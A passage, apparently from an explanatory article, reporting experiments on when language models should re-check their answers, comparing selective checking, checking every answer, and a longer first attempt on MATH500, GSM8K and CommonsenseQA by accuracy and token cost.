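| Check selected answers | 76.3% | 7,104 | 1.0% | 94.5% | 1,335 | 0 |
| Longer attempt, no check | 76.0% | 5,124 | 0 | 94.5% | 1,157 | 0 |

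The "spoiled" columns give the share of all answers that a check changed from right to wrong. On both sets, checking only selected answers gave higher accuracy than checking all of them and used fewer tokens. The accuracy gain on MATH500 could be due to chance, but the drop in spoiled answers was too large for that. On GSM8K, the program checked only 3% of answers and gained about a point, while checking every answer fixed as many as it spoiled.

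The longer attempt did as well as selective checking on both sets and used fewer tokens. On GSM8K it used slightly fewer tokens than the short attempt. A higher token limit doesn't force the model to write more, and an unfinished attempt often needed an extra call to extract an answer.

Unfinished attempts explain most of the results. On MATH500, the short limit cut off 45% of first attempts, and only 12% of those had the right answer. Checking raised that share to 49%. Of the attempts the model finished, 98% were already right, leaving little to fix. The classifier had mostly learned to recognise attempts that were cut off. A simpler version using signals such as the token count and whether the model had finished was only 0.4 points less accurate on MATH500 and equally accurate on GSM8K.

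On a third dataset, CommonsenseQA, which has multiple-choice questions about everyday life, accuracy fell from 76.5% to 72.3% when the model checked every answer. The checks changed 5.9% of answers from right to wrong. Taking the most common of five answers raised accuracy to 78.4%, but used about five times as many tokens as a single attempt. Dip and colleagues recommend tuning the length of the first attempt before adding selective checks.

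These experiments tested answers to reasoning problems, not factual sentences, and the checks used no outside evidence. A model that was never trained on the date of Tarrant's clock can't work it out by thinking for longer. For factual text, searching before writing is the nearest equivalent to a longer first attempt. In the tests of EVER, this step alone produced most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's improvement.
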